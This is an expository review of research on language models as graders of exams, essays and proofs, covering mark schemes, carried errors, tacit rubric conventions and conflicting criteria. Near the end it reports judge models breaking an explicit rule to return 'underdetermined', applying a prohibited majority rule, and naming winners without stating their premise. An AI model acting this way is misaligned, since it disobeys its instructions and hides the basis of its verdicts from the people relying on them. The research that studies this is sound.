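Qwen 3.5 Plus, the best of the four models, gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.9% of answers and was at least two marks out on 26.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks out on 28.7%, GPT-5.2 on 41.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 48.7%. The human markers clearly shared a standard, unlike in the electromagnetism case. When a second person marked 50 of the answers without seeing the first marks, the two agreed exactly on 82% and were never two marks apart.

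Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two. They attributed 26 of these differences to how severely a mistake should be treated, often because the model gave credit for work that followed from an earlier error and the expert did not. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation.

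The expert gave one solution 2 out of 14, while Gemini gave it 11. The problem asked students to simplify a trigonometric function f(x), find f(0), the period and the intervals where the function increases, and prove an inequality. While simplifying, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. Gemini identified the mistake but still gave full credit for f(0) and the period, and partial credit for the steps that followed, as error carried forward.

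Some of this credit is defensible, because 2 sin 2x and sin 2x are both zero when x is zero, so the slip does not change f(0). The credit for the inequality is harder to defend. The student's wrong function had the same minimum over the interval as the right one, −½, so the student appeared to prove what the problem asked. Gemini awarded marks even though its explanation mentioned this coincidence. Carrying an error forward seems fair in a calculation because the method is the same whatever number goes into it, but a proof about the wrong function does not establish anything about the right one.

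Mao and colleagues conclude that the model had less trouble detecting errors than deciding how many marks to deduct for them. That fits this answer well, since a better solver would presumably spot the same mistake and still need to know whether to deduct three marks or twelve.

The results also raise doubts about tests that use answers written by language models, as the typed UCL test did. When the same four models marked 224 synthetic answers to the same problems, all of them did better. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two marks on only 12.8% of the answers. Real students make more varied mistakes, so a grader that handles carried errors well in machine-written answers may not do so in students' answers.

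### Equivalent answers

A grader also has to decide when an answer that differs from the reference is still correct. In an early study of AI marking in physics, *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education*, Mok, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) had four models mark 90 solutions that GPT-4 had written to 30 UCL physics problems. The models made mathematical errors, but they marked substantially better with a mark scheme. The scheme contained only one sample solution per problem, and Mok and colleagues warned that a student can understand the physics but explain it in words the scheme does not use.

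A much larger study shows how a reference answer affects a grader. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models grade GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from GCSE papers, A-level papers and university textbooks. Three people also marked each answer, and their majority mark was the standard. They worked from only the question and the reference answer, without the official marking notes, so that they had the same information as the models.

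When the five models had only the question to mark against, the average of their marks was off by 12.7% of the available marks. Adding the reference answer reduced the error to 8.3%. An individual human marker differed from the majority by 5.1%.

The improvement came from giving full marks to fewer wrong answers. Without a reference answer, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had scored zero. Most of these were plausible but wrong numbers in the right units. With the reference answer, the count fell to 2. But the number of answers that all five models scored zero and the humans marked fully correct rose from 9 to 12. That rise could be chance, given 1,151 questions, but the reference answer clearly did not fix this second kind of mistake.

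One question was how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. The reference answer was 9.4 yards, GPT-3.5 gave 9.361 yards, and all five models marked it wrong. Another was to estimate how many books would fit in a library, and the models rejected an answer that the human marker considered reasonable. They also rejected sound explanations worded differently from the reference.

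The human markers had no written rule on rounding either, so they relied on an implicit convention. They accepted 9.361 for 9.4, a difference of 0.4%, but in another question they did not accept 2.76 kg for 2.59 kg, a difference of nearly 7%. Their tolerance lies somewhere between the two. A percentage alone would not capture it, because markers also care about where the difference comes from. One answer was within about 2% of the reference but came from a wrong derivation, and the humans gave it zero while the models gave it full marks.

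Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models false reference answers, for example with the sign reversed or the number ten times too large. The error rose to 31.6% of the available marks. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to a solution that the human markers considered fully correct. The models seem to treat the reference as the definition of a correct answer, even when they could have checked the physics. That would also explain why they mark 9.361 wrong when the reference answer is 9.4.

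The models' agreement with human markers depended heavily on the question format. Yeadon and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how closely the models and the human markers agreed on the order of the answers. The models' averaged marks had a correlation of 0.85 on the short questions without a reference answer and 0.70 on 771 longer university exam questions. Three models that could read images each exceeded 0.83 on scientific plots. The correlation was only 0.09 on essays about the history and philosophy of physics, but the human markers barely agreed with one another on these, at 0.05, so there was hardly any shared standard for a model to learn.

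### Alternative methods and missing steps

An alternative method is harder to recognise than an equivalent number, because the grader has to follow an argument that the mark scheme does not include. Mao and colleagues expected trouble with this and included a category for valid methods outside the rubric, but none of Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements fell into it.

Gemini was more inclined to accept a method as valid when the expert judged it incomplete. One problem asked for the value of t that makes a sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student wrote a few equations without justifying the key steps, ended with a = 1 instead of a value for t, and left the second part blank. Gemini praised the work as an efficient alternative to the reference method and gave it 7 out of 14, while the expert gave it 1.

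Part of the disagreement is about how much work a student has to show. Another student, asked to find a triangle's area, wrote that the law of cosines made all three sides equal to 3, without showing the algebra. The final area was correct. Gemini gave 14 out of 14, on the grounds that the student must have done the missing work. The expert gave 9 because the rubric required steps that the student had not written.

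Markers do not always insist on every step, and mark schemes sometimes require odd ones. In one UCL problem, the scheme gave a mark for stating that light is an electromagnetic wave. Models often left this unstated and lost the mark, which Donaldson and colleagues call a peculiarity of the scheme. A physicist might well leave it out too. Whether a grader gives the mark depends on whether it is told to be generous about unstated steps or to follow the scheme.

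### Writing the rules into the prompt

Some of these conventions are easy to put into words. The prompt that Yeadon and colleagues used with the reference answers told the grader, in four short instructions, to compare the response with the model solution, give a whole number of marks, avoid inventing criteria beyond what the solution implied, and credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. A separate system message told the grader to be strict about what earned credit.

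The last instruction covers alternative methods, but nothing in the prompt covers answers from the same method that differ only in rounding, such as 9.361 and 9.4. A grader could read the instruction against inventing criteria as forbidding a rounding tolerance. The study did not test the prompt without the instruction on alternative methods, so it cannot show whether that instruction helped.

A rule for carried errors would need more detail. For the trolley question, it might read: "If the speed in part (a) is wrong, recalculate part (b) from the candidate's speed. Give both marks if the method and arithmetic are correct. Do not give the answer mark if the wrong speed makes part (b) trivial." None of these studies tested a rule like this on its own.

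The nearest experiment is in *RealMath-Eval*. Mao and colleagues used a prompt called "Follow-Through First" to tell Gemini 3 Pro to continue incomplete or unclear reasoning in the student's own direction before scoring it. With this prompt, the model was off by at least two marks on 33.9% of answers, up from 28.7%, or about 12 more answers. Exact matches fell slightly, from 37.7% to 36.6%.

This policy is broader than error carried forward because it requires the grader to fill in work that the student left out. It also made an already too generous grader more generous, so the result is not evidence against a precise rule with limits. A prompt that made the model verify the answer first did no better, with 34.8% of answers at least two marks out. When given two marked answers to the same problem, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus still had fewer than 40% exact matches.

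Competition mathematics is a better test of a rule on alternative methods. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 proofs that language models wrote for 145 competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts used it as a detailed guide but could credit other valid methods.

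The researchers then gave AI graders the scheme, a reference solution and one of three sets of instructions. The flexible instructions were to follow the scheme but match valid alternative steps to equivalent points in it. The strict instructions were to penalise any departure. The basic instructions included little about how to use the material.

OpenAI's o3 was most accurate with the flexible version of the instructions, with a mean absolute error of 0.96 points, compared with 1.04 for the basic version and 1.10 for the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller o4-mini did best with the strict version, where Gemini's error was 1.23 points, compared with 1.34 for the flexible one. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need tighter guidance.

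Within each problem, all three models ranked the proofs most like the experts when they had the flexible version, although for o3 it was barely better than the basic one. Gemini and o4-mini were too generous overall, and strict instructions lowered their marks. Another possible reading of the figures, then, is that strictness corrected their general leniency but made them worse at telling good proofs from bad ones. If so, it would be better to keep the flexible rule and correct the leniency separately. However, the differences are small, and the three versions differ in more than one rule.

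### Reading a proof scheme

A marking scheme for a proof also needs rules for combining its points. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one scheme for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving the lemma that completes the argument. These points are additive, so a complete proof gets 7.

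The scheme also caps a proof with a flawed lemma at 5 points, however many it has otherwise earned, and deducts 1 point for a minor gap. It gives no points for work such as merely stating a theorem or checking particular examples.

Suppose a proof earns all 5 points for the first three steps and 1 point for a partial proof of the lemma, for a total of 6. The lemma is flawed, which caps the mark at 5, and the proof also has a minor gap, which takes off 1 point. If the grader subtracts that point first, the total is 5, which is within the cap. If it applies the cap first, the total falls to 5 and then to 4. The printed scheme doesn't specify the order, so either mark is consistent with it. If only the largest single deduction counted, the mark would be 5, since the cap and the gap each take off one point.

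Such rules also prevent a grader from deducting twice for the same flaw. In this scheme, the minor gap is failing to use the fact that two roots are different, which the proof needs to deduce the consecutive zeros. A grader might withhold a point for that step and then deduct another for the gap. When Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs that their best grader had often marked wrongly, they found that common reasons for overly low marks included double-counting one flaw and penalising an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof. Exam boards have a similar concern about slips repeated across a whole paper.

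### Taking the mark scheme away

The most direct way to find out what a mark scheme contributes is to remove it. Ma and colleagues compared four arrangements, including the mark scheme without the reference solution and the reference solution without the mark scheme. A positive offset means the grader was too generous.

| Grader has | o3: mean absolute error | o3: offset | Gemini 2.5 Pro: mean absolute error | Gemini 2.5 Pro: offset |
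|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme and solution | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.34 | +0.63 |
| Scheme only | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.14 | +0.15 |
| Solution only | 1.33 | +0.48 | 1.91 | +1.29 |
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.11 | +1.50 |

The marking scheme helped all six models in the study more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows one way to complete a proof, but not how much credit an incomplete proof deserves. Adding the solution to the scheme made every model mark more generously and increased the error for five of them.

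*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* reports, by contrast, that nearly all of the rubric's value comes from the official answer. This probably depends heavily on the kind of question. A marker needs little beyond the official answer to mark a one-mark calculation, but most of the decisions in marking a seven-point proof concern incomplete work.

Without a scheme, graders also tend to use less of the scale. On proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3 without a scheme or a solution gave 1.7 points too many on average. On proofs that experts had given 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than it did with that information. Ma and colleagues think that a grader without either struggles to judge how far a proof has progressed.

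Earlier physics results are less consistent. In early 2025, Donaldson and colleagues had six models mark typed answers with and without the mark scheme. Removing the scheme raised the correlation with human marks for four of the six models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which went from 0.62 to 0.83. The correlation for o3, the strongest grader, fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Donaldson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reliability fell sharply without the scheme, and they left that condition out of their later tests. The models marked three answers at once in this comparison, which may have blurred the differences between answers, and all six models are now old.

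Different measures can also give conflicting results within one experiment. In the Olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues, hiding the scheme and solution lowered the correlation with the reference marks from 0.67 to 0.46 on one set of proofs, but it also slightly reduced the mean absolute error, from 1.83 to 1.74 points.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Six proofs have expert marks from 2 to 7.

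| Proof | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Grader with scheme | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader without scheme | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With the scheme, the grader ranks the proofs correctly but marks each one two points too low, so the correlation is 1 and the mean absolute error is 2. Without it, the grader gives every proof a 4 or a 5. Two of these marks are exactly right and the other four are two points out, so the mean absolute error is only 1.33. But the marks are a poor guide to which proofs are better, and the correlation falls to 0.29.

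We can't tell from the two averages in the Olympiad study whether its graders behaved like this, although the narrower range that Ma and colleagues found makes it plausible. The study of physics essays by Yeadon and colleagues is a clearer case. Without any guidance, the models' average error was 13.4 marks out of 100. When the researchers added five marked example scripts to the prompt, the error fell to 3.2, but the rank correlation stayed close to zero. The examples had shown the models what marks to expect, and the models gave marks in that range to good and bad essays alike.

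Even a sensible mark scheme can lower an AI grader's agreement with human markers if they used a different one. Ma and colleagues replaced their schemes with new ones, first from the same model and then from a different one. Both times, o3 agreed less with the experts, even though the experts had not followed the original schemes strictly.

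## University coursework and the instructor's private rubric

A university lecturer usually gives students the marking criteria before they start an assignment. The criteria can't list everything the lecturer will look for, because a complete list would give away the answer. The lecturer can write a second, fuller rubric and use it only for marking.

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 11 tasks. Most come from professional work such as law and medicine, but one is to give feedback on students' answers to a course assignment. The instructor grades with a private rubric, which contains the public rubric that students see and adds to it. A model that has only the public rubric must try to assess the answers as the instructor would.

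In an invented example, students must explain why a city's buses lost passengers, and the public rubric requires evidence from a table. The private rubric adds that a good answer should mention that the table's last row covers only nine months. A model given only the public rubric may praise a student for citing the steep fall in that row, while the instructor takes marks off. Although the instructor has written the rule down, it is still an implicit convention for a model that hasn't seen it.

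Ruan and colleagues scored the models' feedback with a checklist of about 19 items per case. One language model extracted what the feedback contained on each item, and another compared this with the expert's feedback. Precision is the share of items on which the expert's feedback contains everything in the model's feedback. Recall is the share on which the model's feedback contains everything in the expert's. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is close to the lower one when they differ a lot. If the model met the precision test on four of ten items and the recall test on three, its F1 would be 34 out of 100.

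The best of the 11 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 35.0 across 100 cases. GPT-4o scored 29.9 and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 9.7. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

We also can't tell from the scores how much the missing criteria matter, because models did badly on most of the benchmark. The highest average over all 11 tasks was 26.8. In another education task, models had to respond to a biology student, and their prompt spelled out the teaching rules, such as giving only indirect hints after a first mistake. GPT-4o did much better there, with 56.9, but written rules don't guarantee a high score, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.4, lower than its score with the public rubric alone.

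The scoring method adds some difficulty, because a model's precision score drops when it makes a sound comment that the expert left out. Two good instructors would also write different comments on the same answer. Comparing the same model's feedback with and without the private criteria would isolate the effect of those criteria better than comparing its feedback with the instructor's.

### What the written criteria leave ambiguous

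Many lecturers have never written down their private rubric. In *Tacit Knowledge and a Mysterious Code*, McGrath and Donaghue (2025) attribute this partly to how lecturers learned to write in their discipline, which was by practice, without having to put its standards into words. They collected 50 rubrics from one British university and examined how each covered academic writing. Only 19 had a separate criterion for it, even though earlier research had found that writing quality influences markers.

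The criteria that did exist were often hard to apply as written. One postgraduate rubric describes how students should use academic literature:

- For 60 to 69, the student reconciles "significant contradictory and/or ambiguous aspects" of the literature.
- For 70 and above, the student uses a wide range of literature critically and engages with it in depth. The description doesn't mention contradictions.

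Suppose an essay uses a wide range of sources in depth but leaves their contradictions unresolved. Read literally, the rubric puts it in the top band. A lecturer might instead assume that each band includes the demands of the one below, which would keep the essay out of both the top band and the next one down. The rubric alone doesn't determine which reading is correct.

Another rubric has the same problem lower in the mark range. Students in the 50 to 59 band must integrate most of their sources into an argument, but the higher bands cover only how well students select sources. McGrath and Donaghue point out that building an argument is the harder skill. A grader that follows the text could give a high mark to a student who chose excellent sources but barely integrated them into an argument.

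Elsewhere, the bands differ only in their adjectives. One set of criteria goes from "logical and coherent" to "clear and appropriate" structure, and two bands of another both require an "outstanding" selection of sources. The university's grid contributes to this because it requires a different description for every band, even when the lecturer has no distinction in mind.

McGrath and Donaghue did not interview the lecturers or watch them mark. Teaching and moderation meetings may have cleared up some of these ambiguities, but an AI grader would not be present for either. To bring out the unwritten expectations, McGrath and Donaghue suggest that a course team read a well-written assignment without looking at the writing criterion, describe the assignment's strengths, and compare that description with the rubric. They have not yet tested whether this exercise produces better criteria.

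### Three universities and 27 prompts

If rubrics are this uneven, giving an AI grader the full text may help at one university and not at another. In 2026, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested this on 153 psychology essays from three British universities with different marking conventions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each marked every essay with 27 prompts, which combined three versions of three ingredients:

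- Criteria: no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric for the assignment.
- Calibration: nothing, the usual distribution of grades (for example, that about a quarter of essays get a First, the top class), or the distribution with a warning that language models bunch their marks around the middle.
- Scoring strategy: give a mark directly, assess three aspects of the essay before combining them, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for it before choosing a mark.

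Corsi and colleagues measured the error as the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference from the human mark. They compared it with the error from giving every essay the average mark.

| University | Best combination | RMSE | Worst combination | RMSE | RMSE if every essay gets the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, distribution and warning, direct | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric, no calibration, direct | 10.94 | 6.95 |
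| B | GPT, full rubric, no calibration, grade band first | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric, distribution only, direct | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric, distribution and warning, direct | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric, no calibration, three aspects | 10.19 | 7.02 |

No single prompt worked best on these essays for all three universities. The best prompts for universities A and C are identical except that one includes the full rubric and the other includes no rubric. At university B, both the best and the worst combinations include the full rubric.

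The ingredient that mattered most also depended on the model. For Gemini, the choice of criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in error between prompts. For GPT, the scoring strategy accounted for 35%. For Claude, the strategy accounted for 32% and calibration for 24%. The other effects were not statistically significant. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 27 prompts, and the plausible range for Gemini's is 29% to 78%. They also don't show which choices raised or lowered error, so Gemini's 57% does not mean that more detailed criteria made it more accurate.

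Corsi and colleagues conclude that a university can't import a prompt from elsewhere and expect it to work. This is sensible advice, but their results don't quite establish it. They chose the best of 81 combinations of model and prompt using about 50 essays per university, then reported the error on those same essays, so some combinations probably came out best by chance. A direct test would apply university A's best prompt to new essays from university C and measure how much accuracy it loses. They have set aside another 611 essays to check whether the chosen prompts stay accurate on new work.

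They also argue that the worst prompts destroy information about the essays, because giving every essay the average mark would be more accurate. But a large RMSE doesn't show that the marks lost information, since a uniformly harsh grader can have a large RMSE and still rank the essays perfectly.

The last column of the table shows the error from giving everyone the average mark, which is larger when marks are more spread out. It is about 60% larger at university B than at the other two. Students there may vary more, or markers may use more of the scale. If the markers are responsible, they are following a convention that rubrics rarely state, and the distribution of grades would convey it better than a longer description of each band.

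### Agreement on the total but not on the parts

Universities often judge an essay on several criteria and combine the marks. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, compared human and AI marks at both levels. They used 50 essays of about 1,500 words by first-year bioscience students, each of which one academic had marked on seven criteria. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the same essays under four conditions. The models received:

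- only the rubric and the essay;
- the rubric and all the essays, one after another in the same chat;
- the human marks for some essays as well;
- the human marks with the marker's feedback.

The models' overall marks looked fairly close to the human ones. The human average was 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. Given only the rubric, ChatGPT-4o averaged 1.2 marks too high, which could be chance. But in the same condition it was 8 marks too low on presentation, so its marks on other criteria must have been too high. The largest gap on any criterion was 16.1 marks, for content, when ChatGPT-4o marked all the essays in one chat.

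Suppose a lecturer gives an essay 58 for content and 72 for language, where the language mark reflects the department's convention of overlooking occasional slips. The AI grader doesn't know this convention and gives 62 for language, but it is too generous about content and gives 68. With equal weights, the two errors cancel and both overall marks are 65, so comparing only the overall marks would reveal neither error.

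Now someone adds the department's rule to the specification. The grader correctly raises the language mark to 72, but its overall mark rises to 70, which is five marks too high. Anyone who checked only the total would conclude that the new rule had made the grader worse and remove it.

Averages over a whole class hide errors in a similar way. On individual essays, the models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human's to 21 above, and their marks for organisation ranged from 37 below to 40 above. Most of these differences were not random variation between runs, since the models usually gave the same essay similar marks when asked again.

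The models also used much less of the scale. The spread of their marks on the separate criteria was between 28% and 76% of the human spread, depending on the model and condition. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80, almost eliminating the 30-mark difference between a weak essay and an excellent one.

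Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. Suppose two lecturers use the same range of marks but their marks correlate at only 0.6. Essays that the first lecturer marks at 50 and 80 would get about 56 and 74 from the second on average, because the first lecturer's extreme marks are partly luck. That is still a difference of 18 marks instead of one, and this effect doesn't explain why the models' marks were so tightly bunched overall. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus of several human markers would be a better standard than one marker's judgment.

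Showing the models more essays did not fix the problem. They bunched their marks most when they saw all the essays in one chat. Adding human marks and feedback improved the marking on a few criteria, but the marks were still more bunched than when the models had only the rubric.

Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric's wording is partly to blame, because top bands that differ only in words such as "excellent" and "outstanding" may not give a model enough information to tell them apart. They recommend describing each band in more objective terms, but did not test a rewritten rubric.

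### How much minor language errors count

An unwritten rule about language could lead an AI grader to make mistakes. A biology lecturer may ignore a few misspellings in a well-argued essay, even if the rubric doesn't say to. The AI grader has to decide whether to deduct marks for them.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, concluded that models mark essays down for such errors more than people do. They had six GPT and Llama models mark two sets of American school essays and one set by undergraduates learning English. A grammar checker found at least one possible error in every essay that human raters had given full marks. The models often gave these essays lower marks and mentioned the errors in their feedback.

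Kay and colleagues cite similar evidence from Talmi and others, who found four models oversensitive to linguistic features in a study of 761 psychology essays. Deborah Talmi also co-wrote the three-university study, which drew on a collection of 764 psychology essays, so the two studies may share much of their data.

Alternatively, the models may have a general bias and would have given these essays lower marks anyway. Three points support this explanation. A model can't give a higher mark to an essay that a human gave full marks, so any disagreement makes the model look harsh. The checker flagged errors in all the top essays in the study, which leaves no clean ones for comparison. Mathew and colleagues also found that the models avoided both ends of the scale.

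Many of the weak essays that Mathew and colleagues inspected were short and contained language errors, yet the models often marked them higher than the human raters did. This also suggests that the models weren't simply stricter about errors. The models may have given these essays too much credit for answering the question and still deducted too much for language, but the two effects can't be separated using the marks alone.

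General harshness can also look like strictness about language. Rao and Callison-Burch added a constant to the AI graders' marks on the ELLIPSE learner essays, and this worked well on all six traits. It should have helped less if the graders had been reacting mainly to errors, because a constant changes the marks of essays with few errors as much as those with many.

The models' feedback suggests that they notice errors, but it is weaker evidence that errors determine the mark. Mathew and colleagues trained a second model to predict the marks from the praise and criticism in the feedback. Criticism of spelling and other conventions was the strongest predictor for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini it was a weaker predictor than praise for ideas. Any extra penalty for language therefore probably varies between models.

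Mathew and colleagues say that existing datasets can't show whether human raters are more tolerant of errors in well-developed essays. Researchers could test this by adding a few language errors to a good essay, changing nothing else, and having lecturers and AI graders mark both versions. The invented marks below show what different biases would look like.

| Marker | Clean version | Version with errors | Difference |
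|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| AI grader that is harsh about everything | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| AI grader that bunches marks around 60 | 66 | 65 | 1 |
| AI grader that punishes errors too much | 72 | 64 | 8 |

The three AI graders give almost the same mark to the version with errors, so you can tell which one needs a rule about language only from their marks on the clean version.

Researchers have already made essay pairs of this kind for other purposes. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used a language model to damage either an essay's grammar or its spelling and punctuation, in order to study how models represent different criteria internally. The two kinds of damage were hard to keep separate, and one version with bad spelling also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences. The pairs are also too extreme for testing how graders treat a few slips, because the damage followed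 descriptions of the lowest band.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added spelling errors to answers and measured the effect on one scoring system built on language models. The average mark hardly changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong, when the text was barely legible. The designers intended this because they did not want students to worry about spelling. So a grader based on language models need not penalize spelling errors, although other systems may behave differently.

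Ignoring language errors would be wrong on some courses. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three Korean language and literature students mark six student essays and 24 by language models, using a rubric with points for spelling and appropriate style. The models' essays scored 18.35 points more out of 100 on average, and those two criteria accounted for 8.19 points of the difference. The exact figures mean little with only six student essays, but the markers did count language when it was in the rubric. A clause such as "Do not deduct marks for isolated slips that leave the meaning clear" would match the biology lecturer's practice but contradict theirs.

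## Criteria that conflict when the rubric does not rank them

A judge can score every criterion correctly and still have no basis for choosing a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two replies to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and each answer passes two.

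| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weights favouring detail | Weights favouring brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score for A and B | | | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.70 |

The rubric lists the criteria without ranking them, so it permits both sets of weights. A verdict for either answer is therefore underdetermined.

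Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner in such a case without stating the extra premise that the verdict needs. The term describes only the output, not what happens inside the model. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) covers a related problem with vague criteria, where a judge must choose one meaning of a word such as "novel" or "harmful" before scoring. In the travel example, every criterion is clear, but their relative weights are missing.

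### Testing whether a rubric supports a winner

Pan and colleagues turn this into a formal test. Each criterion gets a value x of +1 if it favours answer A, −1 if it favours answer B, and 0 if it favours neither. Each also has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The score difference between the answers is:

difference = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The test finds the smallest and largest values that A's score minus B's score can take across the permitted weightings. If both are above zero, the rubric supports A, and if both are below zero, it supports B. Otherwise it supports neither.

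For the travel question, the difference is (w₁ + w₂) − (w₃ + w₄). The two sets of weights in the table give +0.40 and −0.40, so the rubric does not determine a winner. If the author adds that the first two criteria must carry at least 60% of the weight between them, the difference is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and A wins under every permitted weighting without the author having to choose exact weights. If the author had written "at least half", the smallest difference would be zero, and the test would still give no verdict because some permitted weightings produce a tie.

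Many rubrics give no information about weights. If we assume only that every criterion counts for something, one answer beats another only when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This rule is called strict Pareto dominance. If each answer is better on some criterion, we can't justify picking a winner, because the criteria favoring either answer could carry most of the weight.

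If each of five criteria can favour answer A, answer B or neither, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. In 62 of them, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In one, the answers are equal on every criterion. The other 180 are conflicts, where each answer is better on at least one criterion. Real answers aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so we can't infer from these counts how often conflicts occur in practice.

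### Judges that break a stated rule

To see how judges handle conflicts, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Its five criteria, all of which a program can check, are a correct result, two supporting facts, the right format, a word limit and a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly state that 66 is larger than 11, but one includes both supporting facts and exceeds the word limit, while the other stays within the limit and omits a fact.

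The main test used 4,200 pairs, of which 1,345 were conflicts. The judges received only the Pareto rule and a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, so they did not have to read the answers. Their prompt included instructions to return "underdetermined" for every conflict and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

Six downloadable open-weight models took the test without step-by-step reasoning. All six were right on every pair in which one answer dominated or the two were equal. When the criteria conflicted, though, Mistral-Small-24B named a winner 9% of the time, GLM-4-9B 81%, and the other four between 10% and 26%.

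Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to see whether the judges would still choose the same answers. Across five of the models, 577 choices stayed the same, and all of them favored the answer that was ahead on more criteria. The judges were following the majority rule that the prompt had prohibited. In 518 of the conflicts, each answer was ahead on the same number of criteria, and none of the judges' choices in these conflicts stayed the same after the swap.

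The 577 stable choices are about a quarter of the 2,233 winners that the six models named before the swap. Many of the others depended on the order of the answers. On 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A both before and after the swap. Mistral-Small-24B made no stable choices, and named a winner only when the answer with the majority was labelled A.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. In another test, three models judged all 243 combinations in several formats, with and without reasoning. They named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts without reasoning, but in only 2 with it. With reasoning, they also got all the dominance and equality cases right, so they were not simply withholding every verdict. In one of the two errors, the model overlooked a criterion, and in the other it identified a four-to-one conflict but still gave the win to the majority.

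A short program can apply the same rule without errors, so once the criterion scores exist, there is little reason to leave this step to a language model.

### Judges that have no rule to follow

Judges usually receive a list of criteria and a question about which answer is better overall, but no rule for conflicts between the criteria. Pan and colleagues gave the six open-weight models this kind of prompt for 849 of the conflicts, with a tie as one of the options. The models named a winner at least 97% of the time. This didn't break any instruction, since the prompt had no rule for conflicts.

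A stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol with reasoning, behaved similarly, though less often. It read the full answers for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. When the prompt included the Pareto rule, it returned "underdetermined" all 400 times. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified, the model named a winner 176 times, even though its own criterion scores showed a conflict in every case.

In 52 of these 176 replies, the model stated a premise, for example that the winner was ahead on more criteria. It gave none in 119, or 29.8% of the 400, and the remaining 5 were ambiguous.

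The model was more likely to name a winner when one answer led on a larger majority of the criteria. It named one 5% of the time when each answer was ahead on one criterion, 66% when the split was two to one, and 96% when it was four to one. The model behaved as if a large enough majority settled the matter, but the rubric contained no such rule, and someone reading only the verdicts would not know about it.

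The 29.8% figure partly reflects the prompt, which allowed an explanation but did not require one. Of the 119 replies without a premise, 52 contained no prose. The tasks were also artificial. On a small set of real chatbot answers, the same model stated its premise in 29 of 36 verdicts that named a winner in a conflict. Asking for the premise might therefore prevent many of these omissions, although Pan and colleagues did not test this.

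A judge that states a premise may still use a different one next time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges' preferences shift between pairs of answers to the same question. The shifts became substantially smaller when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair.

A judge that breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that has no rule to follow. Better reasoning helps a judge obey an instruction to withhold a verdict, but it can't reveal whether the travel rubric's author cares more about cost or brevity, because the rubric doesn't contain that information. Asking more judges won't supply it either, and judges can share a bias, as when four of the five graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's study marked the ELLIPSE essays too low.

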